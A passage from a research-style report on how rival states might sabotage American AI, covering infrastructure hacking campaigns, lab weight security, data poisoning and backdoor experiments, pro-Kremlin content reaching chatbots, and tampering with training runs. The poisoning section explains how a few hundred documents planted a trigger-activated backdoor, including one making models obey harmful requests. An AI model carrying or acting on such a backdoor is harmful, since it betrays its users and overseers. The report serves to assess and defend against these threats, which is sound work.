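A better argument for the claim is financial. American AI companies are building data centers because they expect to sell to the whole world. If connections were unreliable for months, some foreign customers might switch to the free Chinese models that Lohn described, which they can run on their own servers. American companies would lose revenue, and investors might become less willing to fund new data centers. A cable-cutting campaign broad enough to do this would also disrupt international finance, and a financial crisis could hurt AI investment more than the loss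 of customers would.

But the companies would have ways to keep those customers. They could run more of their models in data centers abroad and give paying businesses priority on the remaining cables. And if China were suspected of the sabotage, its models might not be popular in the countries that had been cut off.

American forces overseas are a more serious exception. In a Pacific war, commanders might depend on AI systems that run in the United States while cables were failing and satellite links were crowded or under attack. Losing help with intelligence or logistics for a day could do far more harm in combat than a week without a chatbot would do to most people. The military can reduce the risk by keeping copies of its models near the people who use them.

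A broad cable attack would probably cost American AI companies money abroad but leave most of their domestic work intact. That would change if developers began spreading single training runs across continents, because the sites would have to exchange data throughout the run.

Cables are a poor target for the kind of sabotage that MAIM predicts. A government that feared an American model could cut every cable in the Pacific and the training run would continue. To stop it, the government would have to attack the data center, its power supply or its software. Cables are a more plausible target for retaliation because cutting them would cause costly and visible disruption, but much of it would affect America's allies and countries with no part in the dispute. The strongest military reasons to cut them would be to isolate Taiwan or hamper American forces, which an attacker would do during a war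 or at the start of one.

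## Have Chinese and Russian hackers been spying or preparing damage?

Chinese and Russian hackers have been both spying and preparing damage. Chinese hackers have mostly stolen information from American technology companies, but one group, Volt Typhoon, has spent years keeping access to infrastructure networks without taking much from them. Russian hackers have gone further and wrecked systems in Ukraine and Poland. None of the publicly documented damage was to American AI.

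### Spying on technology companies

In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its network and stolen intellectual property. They had also targeted at least 20 other large companies. Google believed they mainly wanted to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. The Washington Post later reported that the hackers had also reached a database of surveillance targets, which could have shown Beijing which of its agents the FBI was watching. The Chinese government denied any involvement.

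In 2023 a Chinese group used a stolen signing key to pose as legitimate users and read email in Microsoft's cloud, without disrupting the service. A US government review board counted 22 organizations and more than 500 people among the victims. One was Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, whose department decided which AI chips American companies could sell to China.

The breach at F5 is harder to classify. F5 sells equipment and software that large organizations use to direct and protect their network traffic. In October 2025 it disclosed that hackers working for a state had kept long-term access to its development systems. They had copied part of its source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. F5 didn't name the state. Bloomberg reported that people briefed on the investigation blamed China, so Chinese responsibility is only suspected. F5 found no sign that the hackers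 had altered its software. The theft was espionage, but hackers could use unfixed flaws in F5's equipment to sabotage its customers' networks as well as to spy on them.

In June 2026, Google described a campaign in which hackers linked to China stole data from academic, medical and military research institutions between September 2023 and November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026). The hackers collected any email that contained one of nearly 150 search terms, which covered subjects including military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, AI, unmanned vehicles and medical research. The same month, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers affiliated with China had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the past year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers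 use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

Beijing routinely denies hacking of this kind. These campaigns, along with distillation and thefts by insiders, fit the view that China would rather copy American technology than damage it.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese state group, spied on Americans through their phone companies. US agencies believe it broke into at least nine large telecommunications companies in 2024 (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*). It allegedly accessed communications from the phones of Donald Trump, JD Vance and several Democratic leaders. By August 2025 the FBI had raised its count of victims to at least 200 American companies. The hackers also copied information about court-ordered wiretaps, which a spy agency would want for the same reason as Google's surveillance database.

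A House investigation found a possible connection to data centers. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that three Chinese state-owned telecommunications companies kept equipment, data center space and network links in the United States despite federal crackdowns, and that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. Renting space in a data center does not give a company access to its neighbors' computers, and the fact that a network appears in a route is weak evidence that its owner knew what the traffic was.

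The public evidence on Salt Typhoon points to eavesdropping, but an intruder deep inside a phone company's network may also be able to shut it down.

### Volt Typhoon

The best evidence that China has been preparing to do damage is still the February 2024 advisory *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access*, from CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies confirmed that Volt Typhoon had broken into several organizations, mainly in communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater. The victims were on the US mainland and in territories including Guam, where the United States has important military bases. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

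That would put the first break-ins no later than early 2019. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the campaign only from mid-2021 and calls it espionage, even though analysts have judged that its purpose was to prepare for disruption in a conflict over Taiwan.

The American agencies had several reasons to think the hacking was not ordinary espionage. The victims were an odd choice for spies, since some were small organizations that mattered because they served larger ones or key locations. Once inside, the hackers did very little except study the network and take login data, and security companies did not see them take anything else. They returned to the same organizations for years to check that their access still worked, and they probably copied one victim's login records three times in four years.

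They also tried to reach the systems that run physical equipment. In one confirmed case, they got into a control system and could have moved to a second. The agencies warned that such access could let hackers disrupt energy and water controls or interfere with server room cooling.

The claim that Volt Typhoon took no data does not hold for a later case. The security company Dragos found that the group had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small Massachusetts utility and had copied information about its operating procedures and the layout of its grid. Copying this information was spying in the strict sense, but the layout of a small town's grid has little intelligence value except to someone who might want to disrupt it.

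A US government statement that accompanied the advisory (TSA, 2024) described a strategic shift in Chinese hacking from espionage toward pre-positioning. "Shift" may be too strong, given how much espionage has continued. Ferren, Segal and Doshi put it better in *The Cyber Gap*, writing that China's goal is "not simply espionage". They think China also wants leverage in peacetime and the ability to cause havoc in a war.

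A Chinese government cybersecurity center published several reports in 2024 claiming that US agencies had made up the Volt Typhoon story to win funding and smear China. But The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had linked the hacking of American infrastructure to US support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission and a warning.

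The Journal's account comes from unnamed people on the American side. If it is right, Volt Typhoon's access is meant at least partly to deter the United States from fighting for Taiwan, and the threat is about Taiwan rather than AI.

Volt Typhoon has kept operating despite being exposed. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, has followed the group since the FBI disrupted one of its covert networks in early 2024. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the researchers have notified hundreds of victims and don't consider that a complete count. Michael Horka, who led the research, was struck by how much effort the hackers put into making their operations hard to discover and trace.

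These victims are a more mixed group than those in the 2024 advisory. They include water, energy, rail and emergency services, but also universities, defense contractors and IT companies, which are ordinary targets for spies. China is therefore not necessarily preparing to disrupt all of the hundreds of victims. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the campaign had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. In August, federal authorities had disrupted a yearslong Chinese-backed operation against some of the same kinds of targets. Court records mention the Energy Department and power companies, according to *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026).

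Volt Typhoon's access threatens AI mostly through the utilities that data centers share with other customers. The group started with Guam, so its goal was probably not to slow American AI.

### Damage by Russian hackers

On December 12, 2023, hackers shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, which had about 24 million customers. Many had no service for days, and some places lost their air raid alerts. Kyivstar restored most services in a little over a week. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the attack had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers and "completely destroyed the core of a telecoms operator". He was confident that Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, was responsible.

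The hackers had been in Kyivstar's network since at least May. Vitiuk thought they could have used their access to track phones and intercept text messages. Kyivstar denied that any customer data had leaked. If its engineers had found the hackers in October, they would probably have called the intrusion espionage, and they might have been right about what the hackers were doing at the time.

The attack on Poland was more surprising, because Poland belongs to NATO and is not at war with Russia. On December 29, 2025, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million people. CERT Polska, the national cyber response team, compared the attack to arson and judged that the hackers' only aim was destruction. The hackers damaged equipment at the wind and solar farms, and grid operators lost remote contact with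 them, but the farms kept generating power. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked the hackers' program for erasing data, and the heating stayed on.

CERT Polska linked the attack to a group that Western governments associate with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The security company ESET attributed the data-erasing program to Sandworm with medium confidence. CERT Polska and ESET disagree about which Russian agency was responsible, but both point to Russia, as does the Polish government. Moscow routinely denies carrying out cyberattacks.

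If CERT Polska is right, the attack also changes how to read the group's earlier behavior, because it shows that hackers who had looked like spies for more than a decade were willing to cause damage. The US Justice Department has charged three FSB officers over a hacking campaign against energy companies, including American ones, that ran from 2012 to 2017 and caused no known blackout. At the Polish plant, too, the hackers stole data for months before they tried to erase anything.

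The Polish case is strong evidence that Russia will use destructive hacking against countries it isn't fighting. Like the arson plots in Europe, it fits an effort to punish or weaken countries that help Ukraine, and nobody has suggested a connection to AI. The hackers hit dozens of sites in the middle of winter, but no one lost power or heat, which shows how hard it can be to turn access into lasting damage. Russia is not publicly known to have tried anything similar in the United States.

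### How to tell preparation from spying

Investigators can rarely see an intruder's orders, so they have to infer the purpose from behavior.

| What investigators can check | Typical of spying | Typical of preparing damage |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | Holds secrets | Runs a service that others depend on |
| What leaves the network | Emails, documents and designs | Logins and details of how equipment works |
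| Where the intruder goes | Mail and file storage | Systems that control equipment |
| Behavior over several years | Collects new information | Checks that access still works |
| Tools left behind | Tools for copying data | Tools for erasing data or stopping machines |

Volt Typhoon fits the right-hand column on the first four points, but there is little public evidence on the last. Ferren and colleagues write that China is pre-positioning malware as well as keeping dormant access. CISA and its partners, however, described a group that rarely used malware once it was inside a network, and they gave much stronger evidence of its access than of any tools for causing damage.

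No single sign is enough to conclude that hackers are preparing damage, but several together can make it likely. Suppose that nine in ten break-ins at utilities are espionage, and that hackers preparing damage head for control systems four times as often as spies do. If investigators see an intruder do this, the odds in favor of spying fall from 9:1 to 9:4. A second, independent sign of the same strength makes them 9:16, so preparation becomes the likelier explanation. In practice, the signs are not completely independent. A small water company has few secrets, so even a spy would take very little from it, and investigators shouldn't count the choice of target and the small amount taken as two separate signs.

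The strongest evidence that hackers were preparing damage would be destructive software, or a test that briefly interrupted a service, at a site with nothing worth stealing. At an AI company, an intruder who copies the model weights is spying, but one who ignores them and studies the backups and cooling system is probably preparing to cause damage.

Trying to gain access to a water company's controls is good evidence that hackers are preparing damage, but copying documents doesn't rule out such preparation, as the case of the Polish plant shows. Spies can also receive new orders, and access gained for either purpose can often be used for the other.

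Preparing for an attack also doesn't mean a government has decided to launch one, since militaries plan for wars that their governments hope to avoid. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid, which President Trump denied. If the report was accurate, the United States had done much the same thing it accuses China of, and no blackout followed. Volt Typhoon's behavior is good evidence that China wants the option of disrupting American infrastructure, but it gives little indication of when China would use that option.

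### The Artex break-ins

On December 4, 2026, the New York Times reported that US officials believed hackers tied to China were most likely behind several recent break-ins at federal agencies. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hackers used Artex, which a Chinese engineer had released that summer as a cyberdefense tool. Artex uses AI agents to carry out steps of a break-in that once needed a person, and it relies entirely on outside AI models.

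The hackers got into a system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyze public information. They also appear to have reached the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country share. People familiar with the spy agencies' breach said it had not put classified material at risk, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) also describes an unclassified system, although a headline in The Jerusalem Post called the CIA and FBI systems classified. An official in the office of the director of national intelligence said the breach had not disrupted critical capabilities.

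These look like espionage, because two of the three targets are valuable for the information they hold and no one has reported deliberate damage.

China's role is suspected but not established. In November, investigators did not know who was responsible. One sign pointing to China was the use of Artex, but this is weak evidence because copies of the code still circulate, though the developer took it down in October, and at least one Chinese company sells access to a version. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names North Korean groups as well as Salt Typhoon among its users. Officials have since become more confident, presumably for other reasons. According to *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), none of the agencies had publicly confirmed who did it as of December 5, and Liu Pengyu of the Chinese embassy rejected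 the allegations. Constantin's account, published a day later, adds no public confirmation.

Artex seems better suited to theft than to patient preparation for an attack. Microsoft found that it could go from scouting a target to lasting, privileged access in minutes, but that by default it did nothing to hide. Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American company that builds offensive cyber tools, said its users were "trading off on stealth" and depth. Volt Typhoon has favored both for years. A tool like Artex could still help a government that had already decided to attack, since that government would no longer need to stay hidden and might want to hit many victims at once.

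### How well the AI laboratories can protect their weights

The Financial Times reported the same day that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale. RAND published the scale in 2024 to describe how well a laboratory could protect its model weights from theft. Each level is defined by the strongest kind of attacker the laboratory could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Resources RAND assumed for one operation |
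|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

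A laboratory at level 3 could therefore expect a routine Chinese or Russian operation to steal its model's weights. Such an operation might cost a few million dollars, while the model may have cost hundreds of millions to train. In 2024 RAND's researchers thought that no company could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

Reuters could not verify the ratings, which came from two unnamed people. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, but Anthropic had conceded the main point in its August risk report. It wrote that security for its more capable models was not good enough, and that state hackers using new chains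 of unknown flaws were "out of scope" for its safeguards. It added that no other leading developer met that standard either.

A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so this admission is better evidence than the leaked ratings. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, also told the Financial Times that neither was fully at level 3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the laboratories could do much more and the government should require them to.

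All this makes Gladstone AI's claim that China has almost certainly penetrated the leading laboratories more plausible, but doesn't confirm it. The levels measure what an attacker could do, so a laboratory at level 3 may not have lost anything. They also measure protection against theft, not sabotage, so a company could guard its weights perfectly and still have a vulnerable power supply.

### From email to model weights

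A hacker who can read a company's email does not necessarily have access to its models. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported that the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

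But hackers can use stolen email to get further into a company. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian foreign intelligence had read the email of some senior executives and security staff. Two months later it said the hackers had used what they found to reach some of its source code and internal systems. People email each other passwords, access keys and descriptions of how systems work, so a break-in that starts with email should raise the estimated chance of a deeper one, perhaps by a lot if the company is slow to replace the leaked passwords and keys.

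Weights are also harder to remove unnoticed than email because they are so much larger. If a company capped data leaving the system that holds its weights at 10 megabits a second, two terabytes of weights would take about 18 days to get out, while a five-gigabyte mailbox would take a little over an hour at the same rate. A thief with an insider's help might avoid the cap by carrying the weights out on a drive.

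Access to a phone company is less useful for stealing models. Hackers can use it to learn which researchers talk to whom, where they go and what they write in unencrypted messages, which might help a spy agency recruit one of them. It would not normally reveal weights moving between data centers, because companies encrypt that traffic. Such access could be more useful for disruption, as in the attack that cut off Kyivstar's customers. But a large data center usually has connections from several carriers, so hackers would need to shut down more than one to disconnect it.

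Getting into the training systems themselves would be different, because the same administrator's login might let an intruder copy the weights, alter them or stop the run. Investigators would have to infer the intruder's purpose almost entirely from the intruder's behavior.

*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that, according to Google, China-linked hackers have been running AI inside cloud accounts they broke into, which uses the victims' computing power and reduces the chance that outsiders will notice. These were customers' accounts, not the clusters where laboratories train their models. Artex can also run on American models such as Claude and GPT. Hackers who depend on American AI for their daily work have a small reason to keep it running.

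## Can a rival make an AI model worse?

A skilled attacker probably could make an AI model worse, but no state is publicly known to have done this to a leading American model. Model degradation means making a model less accurate, reliable or safe by interfering with its data, weights, software or hardware. An attacker might poison the training data, fill the web with pages that lead chatbots to repeat falsehoods, or break in and tamper with the model. A rival could also offer a model with hidden flaws and wait for Americans to use it.

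Most of the evidence comes from researchers' experiments. The best-documented real-world attempt is a network of pro-Kremlin websites, and its effect on chatbots seems smaller than first reported.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data to make the model misbehave. Developers take much of their data from the public web, so an attacker can put text where developers will collect it, without breaking into anything.

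*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports the most important experiment so far. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the normal training data. They were trying to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, a trigger phrase was supposed to make the model produce gibberish.

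A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked on models of every size. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, a score for how improbable a piece of text is. A reader can notice that something is wrong when the score rises by 50, and the trigger raised it by more than 200. The models wrote normally without the trigger.

Many researchers had expected large models to be harder to poison because they train on more clean data. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. The largest model in the study trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For that model, 0.1 percent would have been about 155,000 documents of the length the researchers used. Their 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training data.

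Souly and colleagues got similar results with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers turn a raw model into a helpful assistant. This trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. A real attacker would need better access to poison this stage, since fine-tuning data often comes from a company's contractors.

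These results do not show that a rival could sabotage a leading model. The largest models whose size is public have more than 70 times as many weights as the largest one in the study. Gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether a more complex one, such as an AI agent acting maliciously in certain situations, would take more documents. They also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full safety training given to commercial models.

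Such a small number of documents may also be enough only for backdoors. If a trigger phrase appears nowhere else, the model learns about it only from the poisoned documents. A propagandist who wants a model to repeat a false claim about the war in Ukraine has to compete with everything else written about the war, and 250 documents would probably have very little effect.

Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes poisoning a rival's training data as a low-cost method of sabotage. That may well be true, but the method is unreliable. The attacker can't be sure that a developer will collect the documents or keep them after filtering, and might have to wait many months for the finished model to find out whether the attack worked. Poisoning has worked at least once, when a Western researcher used text on the open internet to plant a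 hidden trigger in a DeepSeek model. The research that the article covers leaves poisoning out of its model of how states might degrade each other's AI.

A developer would have trouble noticing a backdoor in ordinary tests because the testers don't know the trigger. But Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the developer can then inspect the data and the model. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that looks for signs of backdoors in models with available weights. Further training on clean data also gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, although the speed varied and the researchers who tested it could not explain why. If a developer finds the poisoned documents, the surest remedy is to remove them and retrain from a copy of the model saved before it was trained on them.

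### The Pravda network

The Pravda network publishes a large amount of pro-Kremlin material that hardly anyone reads. The company NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites, and its *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes about 150 websites aimed at 49 countries. The sites published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. One of the English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month.

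Several research groups think the network's articles are intended for AI systems. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that people around Russian officials had the idea, though he was describing his own methods. The network's operators might also be producing articles in bulk to impress whoever pays them.

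Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, attributed the network to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. In the finding NewsGuard quotes, Viginum calls the company a Russian actor but does not say the Russian government gave the orders.

Articles like these can reach a chatbot through its training data or through the web searches that many chatbots run before they answer. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked for them in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 in November 2025. Even the later figure is a very small share of the archive, since each monthly release contains about two billion pages.

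DFRLab could not properly test whether a model had learned these articles. It used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of them appeared. When DFRLab gave the model the opening sentence of an older article, it reproduced the rest almost word for word. That article, from the Russian state broadcaster RT, told a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. But DFRLab got no such result for another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.

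The RT result shows that propaganda got into the training data of at least one major American model. It doesn't show that a chatbot built on the model would tell users the story was true, because a model can recite an article and still describe it as false. DFRLab says that only a full retrain can remove such material from a model's weights. That seems too strong, because Souly and colleagues weakened a backdoor with further training, and developers routinely correct a model's answers after the main training run.

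It is easier to keep the material out in the first place. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that the developers of TildeOpen, a European model, filter Russian state propaganda, including the Pravda network's sites, out of their training data. DFRLab worries more about small developers, who rely heavily on public archives and may filter them less carefully.

### Why the chatbot audits disagree

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, which made the Pravda network famous, found that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put similar claims to four chatbots and found that only 5 percent of answers supported them (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025).

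Later audits have not settled the matter. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes by far the largest, which used software to write 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine. The British think tank Demos tested claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organization under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). The highest figure comes from the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that rates news sites, whose *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers one American and one French model.

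| Audit | Size | What the questions were about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 10 chatbots, 450 answers | 15 false claims spread by the network | About 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | 13 questions on well-known and obscure false claims | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, 2026 | 5 models, 3,000 answers | Claims from one Russian organization | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
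| GDI, 2026 | 2 models, 256 answers | Contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 5 models, nearly 90,000 answers | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news about Ukraine | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives |

Much of the gap comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral user, as someone who assumed the claim was true, and as someone trying to get misinformation. A hypothetical chatbot might repeat a falsehood 10 percent of the time when the question is neutral, 30 percent when it is leading and 60 percent when the user is seeking misinformation. It would score 33 percent in an audit that used all three styles equally and 10 percent in one that used only neutral questions.

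Those percentages are invented, because NewsGuard's report does not break down its results by prompt style. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told DW that malicious prompts were the most likely to produce false information, but that neutral and leading prompts also produced it.

The wording of a question can affect the answer, even on the same topic. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although the Ukrainian president had never banned Donald Trump's social network. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, often citing Pravda articles. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and their appendix on references to Pravda domains lists none for this question. But they asked in April, after NewsGuard had publicized the false claim, so the chatbots may also have had better sources.

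A question's subject matters at least as much as its wording. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. They collected 416 answers, 32 to each of 13 questions, and 34 of them linked to Pravda sites. Twenty of the 34 were answers to five questions about very specific stories that only the Pravda network had covered, 14 were answers to five of NewsGuard's questions, and none were answers to the three questions about well-known falsehoods. In most of the 34, the chatbot cited the site without supporting its claim.

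GDI chose all its questions from data voids. For example, it asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. When GDI repeated the question eight times, the French model, Mistral Large, sometimes found no evidence of a capture and sometimes stated the capture as fact.

The audits also count different things. GDI's 70 percent includes answers that mentioned a claim and then cast doubt on it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it, or about 20 percent of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48 percent of the answers that repeated it, or about 34 percent of all its answers. NewsGuard counted a repeated claim as misinformation even if the chatbot urged caution, but it counted answers that refuted the claim separately.

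Greene and Shapiro probably give the best estimate for someone asking about the war in Ukraine, because they used far more questions and did not choose them by hand. The rate fell further when the questions came from ordinary news. GDI's figure is a better guide for questions about something that only Russian outlets have covered. The topic also mattered in a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank. According to Riddle, questions about NATO or peace talks drew many more links to pro-Kremlin outlets than questions about Ukrainian refugees, and the language of the question made little difference.

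Alyukov and colleagues conclude that information gaps explain the results better than manipulation does. But both explanations can be true, because a propagandist can create a gap by inventing a story that nobody else has covered. The finding that Pravda links appear mainly for obscure questions is good evidence that the network has had limited reach, but much weaker evidence about what its operators intend.

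Breaking news can also create a gap. In October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. Even if a company corrects such an answer within days, the correction is of little use to people who have already voted.

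Still, chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026). They were also less likely than search engines to pass the falsehoods on uncritically, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

When a chatbot finds a bad page through a web search, the company can block the site without retraining the model. GDI tried this on Claude with 191 sites. Before the block, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and afterwards for one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change. NewsGuard had predicted a similar result, because the network keeps adding sites and the same stories appear in the outlets it copies from.

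This kind of interference makes chatbots less reliable on certain subjects, but it hardly weakens American AI as a technology. A model that is wrong about a Ukrainian village can still write software or help design a better model. The Pravda network therefore looks like an influence campaign that now also targets chatbots, and it gives little support to the prediction that rivals will sabotage AI projects to stop a competitor from getting ahead.

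### Tampering after a break-in

An intruder with enough access to a developer's systems could alter the model's weights, its training code or the software that delivers it to users. This takes much more skill and access than publishing web pages, but it would let the intruder choose the damage more precisely.

In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited a small open model, without retraining it, so that it gave Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edit barely changed the model's score on a standard test. Anyone could download the model, so the demonstration did not involve breaking into a company.

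The clearest public case of someone sabotaging AI training happened in China and involved an insider. ByteDance, which created TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's training work. It denied reports that the damage reached tens of millions of dollars and said its commercial models were unaffected. No foreign government is known to have been involved.

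In July 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, and put malicious instructions into the official product. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that the affected extension had 964,000 installations and that only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running. A hacker who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security. The case shows that one break-in can reach a very large number of users, but the attacker changed the software around the model and left its weights untouched, and there is no public sign that a state was involved.

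Developers can detect changes to a finished model fairly easily by computing a digital fingerprint of the weights when training ends and comparing it with the fingerprint of the copy in use. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. This check does not work during training, when the weights are supposed to change constantly.

Ordinary faults make sabotage of a training run harder to recognize. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. An engineer who sees a strange result during such a run has good reason to suspect a faulty chip before sabotage. But Meta kept the run doing useful work more than 90 percent of the time, so large developers have a lot of practice recovering from failures.

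An attacker who wants to slow American AI also faces the problem that serious damage is easier to notice. Developers can forecast a large model's performance from smaller ones, and they will investigate if a very expensive model falls far short of the forecast. Damage slight enough to pass as bad luck may not slow the company much. A backdoor is an exception, because it can do great harm on a few occasions without lowering the model's usual scores.

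No government, court or company has published evidence of a state altering a leading American model's weights or sabotaging its training run. This is some evidence that it hasn't happened, since researchers and security companies have exposed many Chinese and Russian operations of other kinds. But a developer might mistake sabotage for a technical failure, or recognize it and keep quiet.

### Recovering from saved copies

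Suppose a company plans a training run of 100 days and saves a copy of the partly trained model every evening. An intruder begins corrupting the run on the morning of day 41. The engineers notice three weeks later, on the evening of day 61.

The engineers first have to find the last good copy of the model. If they have a test that reveals the corruption, they can start with a copy from the middle of the training run, and the result will show whether the corruption began before or after that point. Each test halves the number of copies left to check, so six tests are enough for 61 copies. The engineers might then go back a few more days, because the earliest damage may be too slight for the test to detect.

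Now suppose they find the copy from day 40 and need five days to remove the intruder and repair the code. They restart on day 67 with 60 days of training left, and finish on day 126 instead of day 100. The attack has delayed them by 26 days and made them pay for 21 extra days of computing.

The loss would be much larger if the company kept only the last two weeks of copies to save space. All of them would be corrupt, so the company would have to restart the run from the beginning on day 67 and would finish on day 166. Keeping every copy would be cheap by comparison. Each copy is several times the size of the finished weights because it includes other numbers needed to resume training. If each took up 14 terabytes, 100 copies would fill 1.4 petabytes, which a company with a cluster of 100,000 chips could afford.

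Saved copies help only if the intruder can't change them, so at least some should be stored where the training administrators' logins can't be used to change them. Going back to an old copy also doesn't remove the cause of the problem. If the cause was poisoned data that the model hadn't yet trained on by day 40, the restarted run would train on it again unless the engineers removed it.

If the company discovered the damage only after releasing the model, it could restore the previous version, probably within hours or days. It would then have to repair or retrain the new one while customers used the old one.

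A 26-day delay would be expensive and embarrassing, but it is short compared with the roughly seven months by which the best Chinese models trail the American ones. To hold back a leading laboratory for long, a rival would have to sabotage its work repeatedly while its engineers were watching for further attempts, and would probably have to do the same at several companies at once. Such sabotage would matter more near the end of a very close race, when a month might decide who finished first.

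### Foreign models with hidden behavior

Some large American companies use free Chinese AI models. If a model's weights contain hidden behavior, the company downloads that behavior with the model, so a rival doesn't need to break into the company's systems.

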